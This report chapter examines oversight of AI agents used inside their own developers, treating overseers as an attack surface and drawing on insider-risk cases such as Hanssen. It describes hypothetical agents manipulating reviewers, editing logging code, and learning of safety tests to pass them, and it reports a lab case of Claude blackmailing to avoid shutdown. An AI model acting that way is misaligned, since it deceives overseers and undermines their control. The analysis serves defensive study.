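# Overseers as an attack surface when AI agents work inside their own developer

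## AI agents inside the company that builds them

Companies that develop AI models also use them for their own work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both have AI systems write software and help with research, sometimes before anyone outside the company can use them. Staff have to check what these systems do while working alongside them in the same code and often in the same conversations. This raises the question of how well the checks would work if something went wrong with the system being checked.

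An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages. It uses the result of each action to choose the next, whereas a chatbot only returns text and leaves any action to a person. Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that Fortune (2026) described in June, is a typical example. An employee gives it a task in Slack, a workplace chat program, and it breaks the task into stages, works through them without further help and posts the result for the team. Anyone in the channel can watch and redirect it.

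Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company, often before any public release. Definitions of its scope differ. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, counts only systems that the developer keeps exclusively for itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that performs "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. The wider definition fits the problem of oversight better, because an agent with access to a safety team's files is just as concerning when customers can use the same model.

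### What the agents do

AI developers' internal use of agents mostly began with coding. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, the most common uses of Claude were debugging and understanding existing code. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI has disclosed that its research team used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, so one version of the tool helped produce the next.

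Agents' work has since spread beyond code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that take part in Slack chats and schedule meetings, in a company where agents now log more working hours than the staff. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the same study that even nontechnical employees have personal agents that monitor their email and calendars, compile to-do lists from their messages and brief them on upcoming meetings. This matters for the oversight of agents at least as much as the code does, because an agent that sorts a person's inbox handles information about that person and everyone who writes to them, and some of those people may review agents.

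Anthropic reported these figures about itself, and it chose to study its own workforce because it considers itself unusually far along in using agents. Other developers may use agents less, or may publish less about their use.

An agent that cannot search the company's documents or start an experiment is of little use to a researcher, so developers have a reason to grant broad access. Apollo Research, summarising its 2025 report, warned that internal systems might have wider permissions than public ones to use company resources, modify code, execute commands and interact with critical infrastructure.

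### Who oversees them, and with what

An overseer is a person who reviews, tests, approves or can stop an agent's work. The closest overseer is usually the user who set the task and reads the result. Alignment teams test whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer or user did not intend, and security teams investigate when something looks wrong. Executives decide when to release a model to the whole staff and when to release it to the public, largely on evidence from those teams. For instance, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment stress-testing before it opened its Claude Mythos Preview model to wide internal use, according to Charnock and colleagues. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes adding internal auditors, who would check a company's controls and strengthen its board's oversight.

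Outside assessors have had very different levels of access to the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), all at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used only Anthropic's own internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Other assessors have had more access. David Rein, also of METR, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on-site work by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The level of access matters because an assessor who sees only the developer's report depends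 on every person and record that went into it.

Hardly any of these people watch an agent directly. They rely on oversight systems: logs of what an agent did, automated monitors that search those logs, graders, approval tools and mechanisms that stop a job. A grader is a person or program that scores a model's work, either to set its reward in training or to measure its performance on a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* assigns such safeguards by stage. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely, and for public release it adds protection against misuse.

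According to the trade-news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said the monitor for its internal coding agents had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, which went to the safety oversight and security incident teams. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI's own testers deliberately provoking the behaviour, and no conversation reached the highest level of severity. People therefore saw at most about one session in ten thousand through these alerts, and for the rest the company relies on the monitor having sorted correctly. OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately complained about, which is reassuring about the problems people noticed but doesn't show how many problems both the employees and the monitor missed.

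### Why internal use was little governed

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues looked for rules that outsiders had set for AI companies' internal use of their own systems, and concluded that the governance of internal deployment "appears absent". Policymakers had concentrated on public releases, but the most advanced systems exist inside the company first, and they argued that some might never leave it. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour. A company that automates their work can improve its models faster, use the better models to automate more of that work, and pull away from its competitors. It then has less reason to sell its best system and good reason to keep quiet about it.

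The report identifies three features that set internal systems apart. They may run with weaker safeguards than the public version, some employees and other AI systems have privileged access to them, and the company uses them for its most valuable work, above all building the next model. The report then describes two ways this could end badly. In one, a company unknowingly hands its research to a "scheming" system, one that covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, and the system gains resources and influence over its successors undetected. In the other, the system does as its owners wish, and a small group uses it to accumulate power without any government noticing.

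The report's most telling point was perhaps its comparison with other industries. Rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides restrict who may handle a substance and require risk assessments, either before the product reaches the market or regardless of whether it ever does. Stix and colleagues also read more than twenty enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They found that in most of them the word "deploy" could be read to cover internal use, though nobody had yet established that it did. They recommended that companies test for scheming before internal use, limit who may use the strongest systems and for what, share key information with selected officials, and prepare emergency plans with governments. They also recommended a dedicated technical team to monitor internal deployment and a board to make decisions about it.

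This whole argument rested on incentives and gaps in the law. The report documented no harm, and its authors conceded that no public evidence showed whether or not companies were skimping on scrutiny of their internal systems. Anyone who trusted the companies' safety teams could fairly have answered that companies can be careful without being regulated, but outsiders had no way to check whether they were.

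Legislators have since filled part of the gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. Both laws expressly include the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they use a model, including to oversee and evaluate other models. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) found that legal duties still apply mainly to external release, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats whether the EU's main AI law covers internal use at all as an open question. Charnock and colleagues add that SB 53 and the EU code don't specify exactly what developers should disclose about internal deployments, and that regulators without access to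 the models will struggle to verify what they receive. They propose starting with four disclosures, including the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. For now, people whom the developer employs or invites in do most of the checking.

### Overseers as an attack surface

In computer security, an attack surface is all the points at which a system, including its people, could be reached and made to fail. The attack surface of a bank's website includes the login page, the server software, and the employee who resets passwords over the telephone. When the system is a developer's oversight of its own agents, the attack surface has three main targets.

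An agent could target people, automated judges or other oversight systems. It could misinform, persuade, overload or pressure people such as users, safety team reviewers, executives and assessors. Automated judges are the graders and monitors that score an agent's output or raise an alarm about it. Strictly, they are oversight systems too, but they deserve separate treatment because many of them are language models, which text can mislead much as it can mislead a human reader. The other oversight systems include logs, approval tools and stop mechanisms. An agent would need technical access to tamper with a log file, because it can't change one by argument. This danger is real, since OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that models running with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity tests compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

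The main subject here is the people who oversee the agents. Engineers can repair a faulty grader or lock down a log, but someone has to decide that it needs doing. People also decide whether to grant an agent access, act on an alarm or release a model, and they base each of these decisions on their judgment of what they have read.

### Observing, influencing and holding permissions

An agent might observe an overseer, influence one, or hold permissions over a system the overseer depends on. Discussions of this risk often don't distinguish between these. An invented example shows how they differ.

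Suppose a coding agent maintains the software that a company uses to run its training experiments. Engineers report faults in a dozen chat channels, so the agent has read access to all of them, including the safety team's. When the agent finishes a task, it writes a summary, which a reviewer reads before approving the change. The agent can also edit the code that produces the company's activity logs, which is in the same repository as everything else.

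When the agent reads the safety team's channel, it observes its overseers and may learn who reviews what, which behaviour worries the team, or when the next test will run. This exposure matters even though it changes nothing in the company and the agent may never use what it learns. One drawback of publishing details about safeguards, according to Charnock and colleagues, is that a misaligned model could use them to evade the safeguards. An internal channel will usually hold more such detail than a public document.

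When an agent summarises a change for a reviewer, it influences the decision through the reviewer's judgement. For example, the reviewer may spend only two minutes on a change because the agent described it as routine. Most influence of this sort is harmless, and an accurate summary is supposed to affect the decision. Manipulation is a narrower category, which means changing someone's decision through deception, pressure or exploiting their weaknesses, in a way that harms them or their employer.

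An agent with permission to edit the logging code could change what the log records unless someone else must approve the edit. The security team would then go on reading the log as though it were complete. This doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief beforehand, and the agent has the permission whether or not it ever edits the file.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one of these does little for the others. If the company removes the agent from the channel, the reviewer still depends on its summary. If the reviewer reads the changed code instead of the summary, the agent can still edit the log. The three also have to be checked in different ways. An administrator can establish in an afternoon which files an agent may edit. Access records will show which messages it opened, but not what it inferred from them. Finding out whether its summaries sway reviewers requires an experiment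 with reviewers. The three can also reinforce each other, since an agent that has read how a particular reviewer works is better placed to write a summary that reviewer will accept.

### Harm without malice

Oversight can fail without anyone intending it, although the word "attack" suggests an attacker. Suppose the hypothetical agent has no hidden aims. Its training favoured short, confident summaries, so it leaves out a failed test that looked irrelevant, and the reviewer approves a faulty change. When asked to make the software faster, it deletes a slow logging step, and the security team loses a record it relied on. When it finds details of an upcoming safety test in the channel, it adjusts the code to pass, trying to be helpful.

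The cause may be an honest error, an agent too eager to finish its task, an agent that an outsider has hijacked, or an agent that schemes in Apollo's sense. These all look the same to the reviewer at the moment of approval, because in each case the summary seems fine but the picture it gives is wrong. Once an engineer has fixed an honest error, it generally stays fixed, while an agent working against its overseers might look for another way round, so defences that suffice for the error may be too weak for the schemer. Employers have long faced a similar range of causes among their human staff, from carelessness to sabotage, which security specialists treat as insider risk.

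## Insider risk and how far it fits an AI agent

### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes a contractor or a repair person with a badge as well as staff. CISA describes the threat as the possibility that an insider will use their access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm.

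CISA divides unwitting insiders into the negligent and the accidental. Negligent insiders know the rules but ignore them, such as by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door. Accidental insiders make mistakes, such as mistyping an address and emailing a sensitive document to a competitor. Witting insiders act for personal gain or out of a grievance, sometimes together with outsiders who recruited them.

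Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, define "insider" more narrowly, as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". Paul Martin once headed the British government's authority on personnel security, which had a similar definition until 2023. According to Martin and Mercer's *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, the authority's new definition counts everyone with access as an insider and reserves "insider threat" for the few who pose a heightened risk. Whether someone is an insider therefore depends on their position under the new definition and on a judgement of their conduct under the narrower one, a difference that becomes important when the insider is a machine.

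Engineers can build barriers that keep outsiders out without anyone having to watch them. For example, a social network's software should never show a member a stranger's private messages, whatever the member types into a post. The engineers who maintain that software are harder to guard against because they need access to the machines that hold the messages. No fixed rule can distinguish a repair from a theft in advance, so the company has to rely on colleagues to read the engineers' changes and approve their riskier commands.

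Martin and Mercer point out that insiders also understand the organisation and its security, and that some have authority over others. Their harmful actions tend to look like ordinary work. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Mika Aalto, who runs the security company Hoxhunt, described the search for these insiders as a hunt for "needles in boxes of needles".

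### How organisations guard against their own people

US agencies that hold classified information must have a programme to deter, detect and mitigate insider threats. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains that the programme must also cover information stored outside computer networks and the people with physical access to it. Private companies borrow many of the same practices.

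Before giving people access, an employer vets them by checking their identity, past jobs, criminal records, debts and any ties to hostile groups. Vetting keeps out some people who already have bad intentions or a weakness that others could exploit. It can do little about people who change later, and Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned only after they joined.

Employers therefore use continuing evaluation, repeating the checks for as long as the access lasts. They may reinvestigate staff every five years, require yearly financial disclosures, monitor their network activity, or give them random polygraph (lie detector) tests. These methods can catch a change of circumstances and may discourage someone who is tempted, but they can also fail badly. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraphs while living far beyond his visible means, as Melissa Graves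 recounts in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026).

Under a two-person rule, nobody can take a sensitive step alone. In a technology company, a second engineer might have to approve any command that reads or changes customer data. A lone wrongdoer then has to recruit or deceive a colleague. The colleague can also catch honest mistakes, but only if they actually review the command.

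Agencies also ask staff to report foreign travel and contacts, and to report colleagues whose behaviour worries them. A hostile service usually has to approach someone before it can recruit them, so early reports can stop the relationship before the service gains anything from it. The reports are only useful if they reach someone who can combine them.

Rotating staff between posts means a newcomer sees the previous holder's files, which makes a long deception harder to keep up. But people who move often tend to collect access, because nobody cancels the rights from their last job. Martin and Mercer note that cyber security specialists call this privilege creep.

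Finally, investigators keep an inquiry secret from its subject. A subject who knows about it can destroy evidence, stop for a while, or steer suspicion elsewhere. Secrecy is particularly difficult inside a security service, because the subject may work down the corridor from the investigators and use the same computers.

### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen worked for the FBI for 25 years, mostly in counterintelligence against the Soviet Union, and spied for Moscow on and off for more than twenty of them. After his arrest in February 2001, the Justice Department's Inspector General examined how the bureau had missed him. The public findings are in *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), which draws on more than 200 interviews, including extensive ones with Hanssen.

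FBI agent Robert Hanssen began spying for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, in 1979 and stopped in 1981 after his wife caught him reading one of its messages in their basement. From 1985 to 1991 he sold secrets to the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, for at least $500,000 in cash and three diamonds. He started spying again in 1999. He betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom the Soviets executed. He also gave the KGB an FBI analysis of possible Soviet spies inside American agencies, so Moscow could read what the bureau thought about spies like him.

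His jobs gave him most of what he needed. In New York in the late 1970s, while still on an ordinary crime squad, he spent hours reading Soviet espionage files in an unmonitored room that anyone could enter. He later ran the New York office's counterintelligence database. In 1987 he returned to a supervisor's post at headquarters. He told the Inspector General that he had found the post "overwhelmingly attractive" because it gave such broad access.

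In 1995 the FBI sent Hanssen to the State Department as a liaison officer, where he worked a few hours a day unsupervised. The bureau also gave him a desktop computer connected to its Automated Case Support system, which held its electronic case files. He ran thousands of searches there for material he had no professional reason to see. He regularly searched for his own name, his home address, and the places where he and his handlers left packages and signals, to reassure himself that nobody was investigating him.

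In the spring of 1999, one of Hanssen's searches turned up the FBI's most important Russian espionage case, a hunt for a KGB spy. Hanssen was the spy, but the investigators had settled on a CIA officer, whose real name Hanssen learned within a day. The FBI had meant to keep the case documents out of the system because many staff distrusted its security, but people uploaded a good number of them through poor training or error. Hanssen decided to warn the KGB and "save" the suspect. The Inspector General gives this discovery and debt as the two reasons he went back to spying that year.

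Hanssen seems to have reacted to an investigation before. He broke with the KGB in December 1991 and said he did so out of guilt, but the Inspector General was sceptical. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and Hanssen knew that the FBI and CIA had just begun a new joint search for a mole. In 1993 he approached a GRU officer in a garage, the Russians protested to the US government, and the FBI opened an inquiry, which Hanssen also followed on the computer.

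The searches could have given him away. The case system kept an audit trail, a record of who had looked up what, but the FBI consulted it only after someone had alleged wrongdoing. An innocent explanation for his searches would have been hard to invent. There were other chances as well:

- In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's dresser. The supervisor dismissed it, in part because no procedure required him to pass it on.
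- In the early 1990s Hanssen broke into colleagues' computer files, then reported this himself as a demonstration of poor security, and nobody questioned it.
- Later, technicians found that he had tried to install password-breaking software. He said that he had needed it to connect a colour printer.
- The FBI reinvestigated his background once in 25 years and left the warning signs unresolved. It never gave him a polygraph or asked for a detailed statement of his finances.

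In late 2000 the bureau received information that identified him. It lured him back to headquarters with a senior post in computer security so that colleagues could watch him more closely. He started in January 2001, and agents arrested him five weeks later, after he had left another package for the Russians.

An insider who can see an investigation can lie low when it comes close and carry on when it goes elsewhere. But the Inspector General judged that Hanssen was reckless, and that he survived because the FBI had weak internal security and was reluctant to look for a spy in its own ranks. His view of the investigation wasn't the main reason he lasted so long, and the bureau fixed on the CIA officer without any help from Hanssen. Access to the case system did give him confidence and, in 1999, a reason to resume spying.

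Two of the Inspector General's 21 recommendations address this directly. One called for an audit programme to detect staff who use the bureau's computers to find out whether they are under investigation, and the other for written rules on removing possible suspects from a case. The review also proposed a senior post in the counterespionage section that officials from other agencies would hold in turn, which would apply rotation to the overseers.

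The FBI's reforms did not end the problem. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) describes Leandro Aragoncillo, an analyst who joined the FBI in 2004. He passed a background investigation and a polygraph, then downloaded and printed 101 sensitive documents about the Philippines and sent them to current and former officials there. In November 2004 a colleague saw an odd search on Aragoncillo's screen and, with Hanssen in mind, reported it. The security officer doubted that anything was wrong, because the screen faced the room and he thought a spy would have been more discreet. The review also reports that the FBI did not agree until 2007 to create a unit whose sole job was to find out whether someone had penetrated the bureau.

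### The case for treating AI as an insider

An agent that can read a safety team's incident channel is in much the same position as Hanssen at his terminal, even if it never looks itself up. The audit that would have caught him is harder to apply to an agent, because he had no work reason to search for his own address, while an agent that helps improve its own model has good reason to search for that model's name routinely. A developer would get more from monitoring who opens particular files, such as plans for upcoming tests, than from monitoring an agent's searches about itself.

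Martin and Mercer argue that much more of the concept of insider risk applies to AI. They say their definition works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". They compare human and AI insiders on several characteristics and find that most apply to both. An insider may act on its own or under an outsider's direction, and an attacker can slip instructions to an AI system much as a foreign intelligence service might recruit an employee. Either kind of insider may arrive with a harmful tendency or acquire one later. An AI system might change after new training data, or after well-meaning developers have edited its instructions many times. Both are also subject to privilege creep, since an AI system could persuade an administrator that it can't finish its work without more access.

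They sort the protective measures by when an organisation applies them. Before trusting an AI system, the organisation could test it, study the data that went into it and read its model card, a developer's summary of the model's purpose and performance, which they liken to a CV. Afterwards, it could use access controls, monitoring, channels for reporting concerns and, as the final sanction, decommissioning. Governance and security culture support both stages. Most of the later measures carry over from people to AI systems with little change. The earlier ones need more imagination, because an AI system has no criminal record or school certificates to check.

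This is an argument by analogy, and Martin and Mercer acknowledge that both sides of it have little support. They call personnel security an immature discipline in which many customs have only a limited basis in evidence, and they describe the evidence on AI insiders as "flimsy". Borrowing from personnel security gives a developer a good list of things to consider, but little assurance that any of them works.

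In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue to the US government, on behalf of Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, that misaligned AI is an insider risk. They define insider risk as authorised access combined with actions that can do damage, and argue that AI models now meet both conditions. As evidence of access, they note that models run on the Pentagon's classified networks and that the Pentagon's general AI platform has had more than 1.3 million users. As evidence of harmful action, they cite laboratory tests in which models sabotaged tasks, leaked information or lied about what they had done.

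They argue that the rules have a gap here because most American definitions of an insider refer to "a person" or "personnel". A programme built on those definitions may never examine a model, which could make the model riskier than a human with the same access. They ask the government to test models adversarially in the setting where the models will work, monitor them continuously, and maintain controls that prevent harm even when testing and monitoring miss something. They also say officials should decide in advance which behaviour would disqualify a model from access.

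CISA updated its guide to mitigating insider threats on 9 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld notes that the guide doesn't cover AI systems as insiders, and quotes several security executives who think this is the more urgent problem. Most of them sell products for it, so they have a financial interest in that view.

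Pistillo and colleagues go further than their evidence when they call the two kinds of risk "functionally indistinguishable". The claim is fair about consequences, because a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaked it. It is weaker about likelihood, and they concede that misbehaviour in a contrived test doesn't mean a model will behave that way at work. It is weaker still about remedies, because several practices that restrain people don't restrain a model.

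Their memo is about government users, who buy their models. A developer has the advantage of training its own model, but it also has agents working on the tools that check agents. Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a US military college, offers the closest human precedent. Kim Philby, a Soviet spy in Britain's MI6, rose to head the section that worked against Soviet intelligence. That position let him see what MI6 suspected and which doubts were emerging.

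### Broad access and large numbers

Some researchers who study AI control worry that security teams at AI companies mistakenly picture agents as outsiders who will work through a small, tightly restricted set of tools. An agent that does the job of an engineer or a researcher probably needs an insider's access, much of it too varied to control with fixed rules.

A company can rely on its engineers to review each other's work because their number is limited and so is the amount each produces. It has far too many users for that, so it controls them with automatic barriers. Neither method suits AI agents well. Agents need the same access as staff, so the automatic barriers don't fit their work, and human review is too slow when they outnumber the staff.

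Dismissal is also a weaker safeguard against an AI agent than against a human insider. A human gets few attempts at defeating the company's security, because they may be fired after the first one that fails. Stopping one session of an agent leaves the others running, and withdrawing the whole model would interrupt work across the company.

All of this depends on agents needing such wide access, which is a forecast about how companies will work. A developer could instead divide a job among several agents with narrower permissions. That would be slower and less convenient, and the researchers who raise the worry expect competition to push developers toward wide access.

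### Where an agent differs from an employee

Hanssen's colleagues mostly didn't share whatever was wrong with him, so the FBI could ask almost any of them to watch him. A developer's agents may be thousands of copies of a single model, and if training has left a fault in that model, every copy has it. This weakens the practices that depend on someone else checking the work. A two-person rule does little if the approver is another copy with the same fault, and rotating a post between copies changes nothing.

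Each copy of a model has its own instructions and has read different material. If a malicious web page hijacks one agent, a second copy that never saw the page may well notice the odd result. Review by copies should therefore work tolerably against hijacking and occasional slips. It should work worst against problems the model learned in training, which all the copies share. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other, which helps to the extent that the vendors' training differs.

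Deterrence is the other large difference between human insiders and AI agents. Hanssen told his debriefers that he "would never have done it" if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, and he said financial disclosure was the measure most likely to have stopped him. An agent has no bank account to disclose and can't be imprisoned. Martin and Mercer doubt whether anyone could hold an AI system accountable in a meaningful sense, and their proposal for deterrence targets outsiders who might try to subvert one.

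Threatening the model itself with decommissioning might even backfire. In March 2025, Martin and Mercer thought it unlikely that a system would turn hostile just because its owner planned to retire it. Three months later, as Graves recounts, Anthropic reported a laboratory scenario in which Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive to prevent its own shutdown. Anthropic has since brought the rate of blackmail close to zero in a newer model, but the earlier result is still a reason to be cautious about relying on decommissioning as a punishment.

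However, a developer can examine an agent in ways that an employer can't examine a person. Martin and Mercer observe that a model never tires of questions, and that with enough resources an evaluation might take a day, while judging a person's reliability takes much longer. The developer can place the same model in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail each time. It can also copy the model, pause it, and study its training data and internal activity. As Graves argues, an institution would find it hard to defend choosing not to inspect a trusted system when it could.

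A model that recognises a repeated test may behave differently in it, which gives it an advantage like Hanssen's. Graves describes an Anthropic tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Its translations suggested that two Claude models believed they were being tested more often than their answers revealed. A polygraph examiner has a similar difficulty with a practised liar, but has no comparable tool for checking the answers. The translations are only partial, so they can raise suspicion more easily than they can rule it out.

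A test result also goes out of date, because an update can change a model's behaviour overnight, whereas an employee who passed vetting last year is still more or less the same person. Martin and Mercer warn that systems already in use may get less scrutiny when they are upgraded than before their first deployment. Graves would recheck them periodically, as agencies do with cleared staff, and again when the training or the task changes.

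Records are the developer's clearest advantage. In 1987 an FBI task force tried to work out how the bureau had lost its two best Soviet sources, and couldn't establish which employees had seen the sources' files. With an agent, a developer can log every file it opens and every command it runs, and keep whatever it writes as it works. But the FBI also had a log of Hanssen's searches, which was no use until somebody had a reason to read it. Recording everything is now easy, but the attention of people and monitors that can recognise what matters is scarce.

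### Whether "insider" implies intent

One may object that the vocabulary of insider risk is misleading. "Insider" suggests a traitor with a motive, so people may see betrayal where a machine has only followed its instructions badly. Martin and Mercer themselves discuss a test that lends support to this objection, in which a model traded shares on an inside tip and hid the reason from its manager. They argue that this behavior doesn't require the model to have intended deceit as a person would. The model's instructions implied that management disapproved of such trades, but a model aiming to make money may not draw the same conclusion from them as an employee would.

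Pistillo and colleagues reply that insider risk has never required malice, since the official definitions include people who do harm through carelessness or mistake, and people who believe they are doing right. They are correct about the definition. The British authority's newer wording defines an insider as anyone with access, so calling an agent an insider doesn't accuse it of wrongdoing. Martin and Mercer's own definition is harder to defend, because it is odd to say that a system has betrayed someone's trust by misreading a file.

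The reply answers only part of the objection, because the word also affects which remedies people choose. Financial disclosure and polygraphs are meant to uncover or discourage deliberate wrongdoing, and nearly all the famous cases that shaped the field are about spies. For unwitting harm, employers rely more on training, clearer procedures and systems in which a single mistake can't do much damage. CISA accepts that organisations can reduce accidents but never prevent them all, so a developer has to plan routinely for unwitting harm. Limits on what an agent can see and change work the same way whether or not the harm is deliberate, and of all the measures they depend least on guessing what goes on inside the model.

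## What an agent can observe and infer about its overseers

An agent with permission to open a safety researcher's messages may never open them, and if it does, it may learn nothing about the researcher, so it helps to separate four steps. An agent has access to data about a person when its permissions let it open the data. It reads the data when the text enters its context. It infers something when it works out a fact that the data don't state, for example that a reviewer who approves long changes within two minutes isn't reading them. It uses the inference when it acts differently because of it, perhaps by sending that reviewer its riskiest change.

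Access, reading, inference and use each need separate evidence. A list of permissions establishes access, and a log of opened files establishes reading, but an inference may leave no trace unless the agent writes it down. Showing in an experiment that a model can draw an inference when asked doesn't show that an agent will draw it unasked during a task. Use is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that the agent would have acted differently with another person on duty. Most of the public evidence is about access and the ability to infer.

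### What agents can read

Companies give workplace agents access to chat, email, calendars, documents and code reviews because the work happens there. These records also reveal a lot about the people involved, even if nobody writes anything indiscreet. A calendar shows when someone is on leave and which teams they meet. Code-review comments carry a name and a time, so a few years of them show what each reviewer has objected to and what they have let through.

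Quiroz-Gutierrez describes personal email and calendar agents at Anthropic. An overseer who refuses to use one still appears in the inboxes of colleagues who do. Staff also have a reason to put more of their work where agents can read it. The study by Wilmers and colleagues, as Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes it, describes work done privately, by direct message or in an unlogged meeting, as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". An agent can't take account of a decision that two people reached in a corridor. *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026), a November column in The Irish Times, describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in a form that AI can harvest, and hypothetical systems that listen to every meeting and Slack chat.

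For most teams this means giving up some privacy for convenience. It is a bigger problem for overseers, because some of their work, such as planning a surprise test or discussing a suspicion, depends on agents not seeing it. The FBI had this problem when staff uploaded documents from its mole hunt to the case system that Hanssen searched. A habit of logging everything makes such slips more likely.

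The workforce study shows how much such records can reveal. A Chinese news report on it, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, lists its sources as employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, surveys, internal communications, calendars, hiring scorecards and 17 interviews. Anthropic's researchers could use these to follow how people's work changed as they took up new tools. But these were human researchers with the company's approval to combine the data, and the study does not establish that an agent at Anthropic can open the safety team's plans. A personal agent may see only its owner's mailbox, and a company can close a few channels while keeping most open.

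### Inferring traits from ordinary text

People reveal more in writing than they mean to. For example, a complaint about a late tram and a pile of exam papers gives clues about where the writer lives and what they do. The best-known early test of whether language models pick up such clues came from Staab and colleagues in 2023. *SPARC* (2026) recounts that they hand-labelled 520 real Reddit profiles with eight personal attributes and found that models could infer the attributes without having memorised the posts.

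That ability isn't uniformly reliable, though researchers now treat it as settled. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a case study in which six frontier models misjudged an author's age. Their confidence didn't reliably indicate whether they were right, and asking them to explain themselves didn't correct the mistake. The paper also describes a test in which eleven models attributed quotations to speakers. Accuracy differed widely by the speaker's race and gender, mostly when the models had to reason from indirect evidence instead of recalling a known quotation.

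An agent could therefore be confidently wrong about an overseer, and the mistake could do harm. For example, it might take an experienced reviewer for a beginner and leave out technical detail that the reviewer needed. *SPARC* also points out that the main datasets for this research consist of social media posts, so they provide little evidence about transcripts of speech, which an agent that summarises meetings would read.

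A larger gap is that the Reddit experiment didn't measure how carefully someone reads, what worries them or when they are busy. Knowing these things would help an agent get round a review more than knowing the person's age, occupation and the like. An agent might easily work some of them out from a code-review history, which records how long each approval took, but this is a guess, since none of these studies tested it.

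### Putting a name to a text

Studies from 2026 test whether a model can identify a person as well as infer their traits. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user. It correctly identified 226 (67%), and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

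The researchers acknowledge that people who advertise their identity are easier to find than people who hide it. They also tested the agent on 33 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published with some details redacted. The researchers judged that it identified nine correctly, but they had no official list to check against. In a larger experiment, they matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against some 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 90% of matches were correct, their method found about 55% of the accounts, while an older technique that relied on structured data found 0.1%. The models reduce the effort needed to identify people, so those who weren't worth an investigator's time are less protected than before, though Lermen and colleagues don't think the models find anything a skilled investigator would miss.

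Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested models without even a web search. They gave each model a single text and a short prompt asking who wrote it, with no list of candidates and no other writing samples. Their largest private collection was 15,136 reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference that never published the reviews or revealed who had written which. One of the researchers had helped run the conference, and he did this part alone so that his colleagues wouldn't see the reviews. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer, one of 3,342 people, 55% of the time. Giving it the conference's public list of reviewers raised its accuracy to 76% on a sample of 2,000 reviews. The maximum possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

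The results depended heavily on how familiar the writer already was to the model. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each reviewer. It had identified the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it rated most familiar and for none by people it rated unfamiliar. On Reddit, it named the account behind 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, and 2% of comments by users with none. Longer reasoning helped mainly with accounts that were slightly familiar to the model, raising accuracy from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest.

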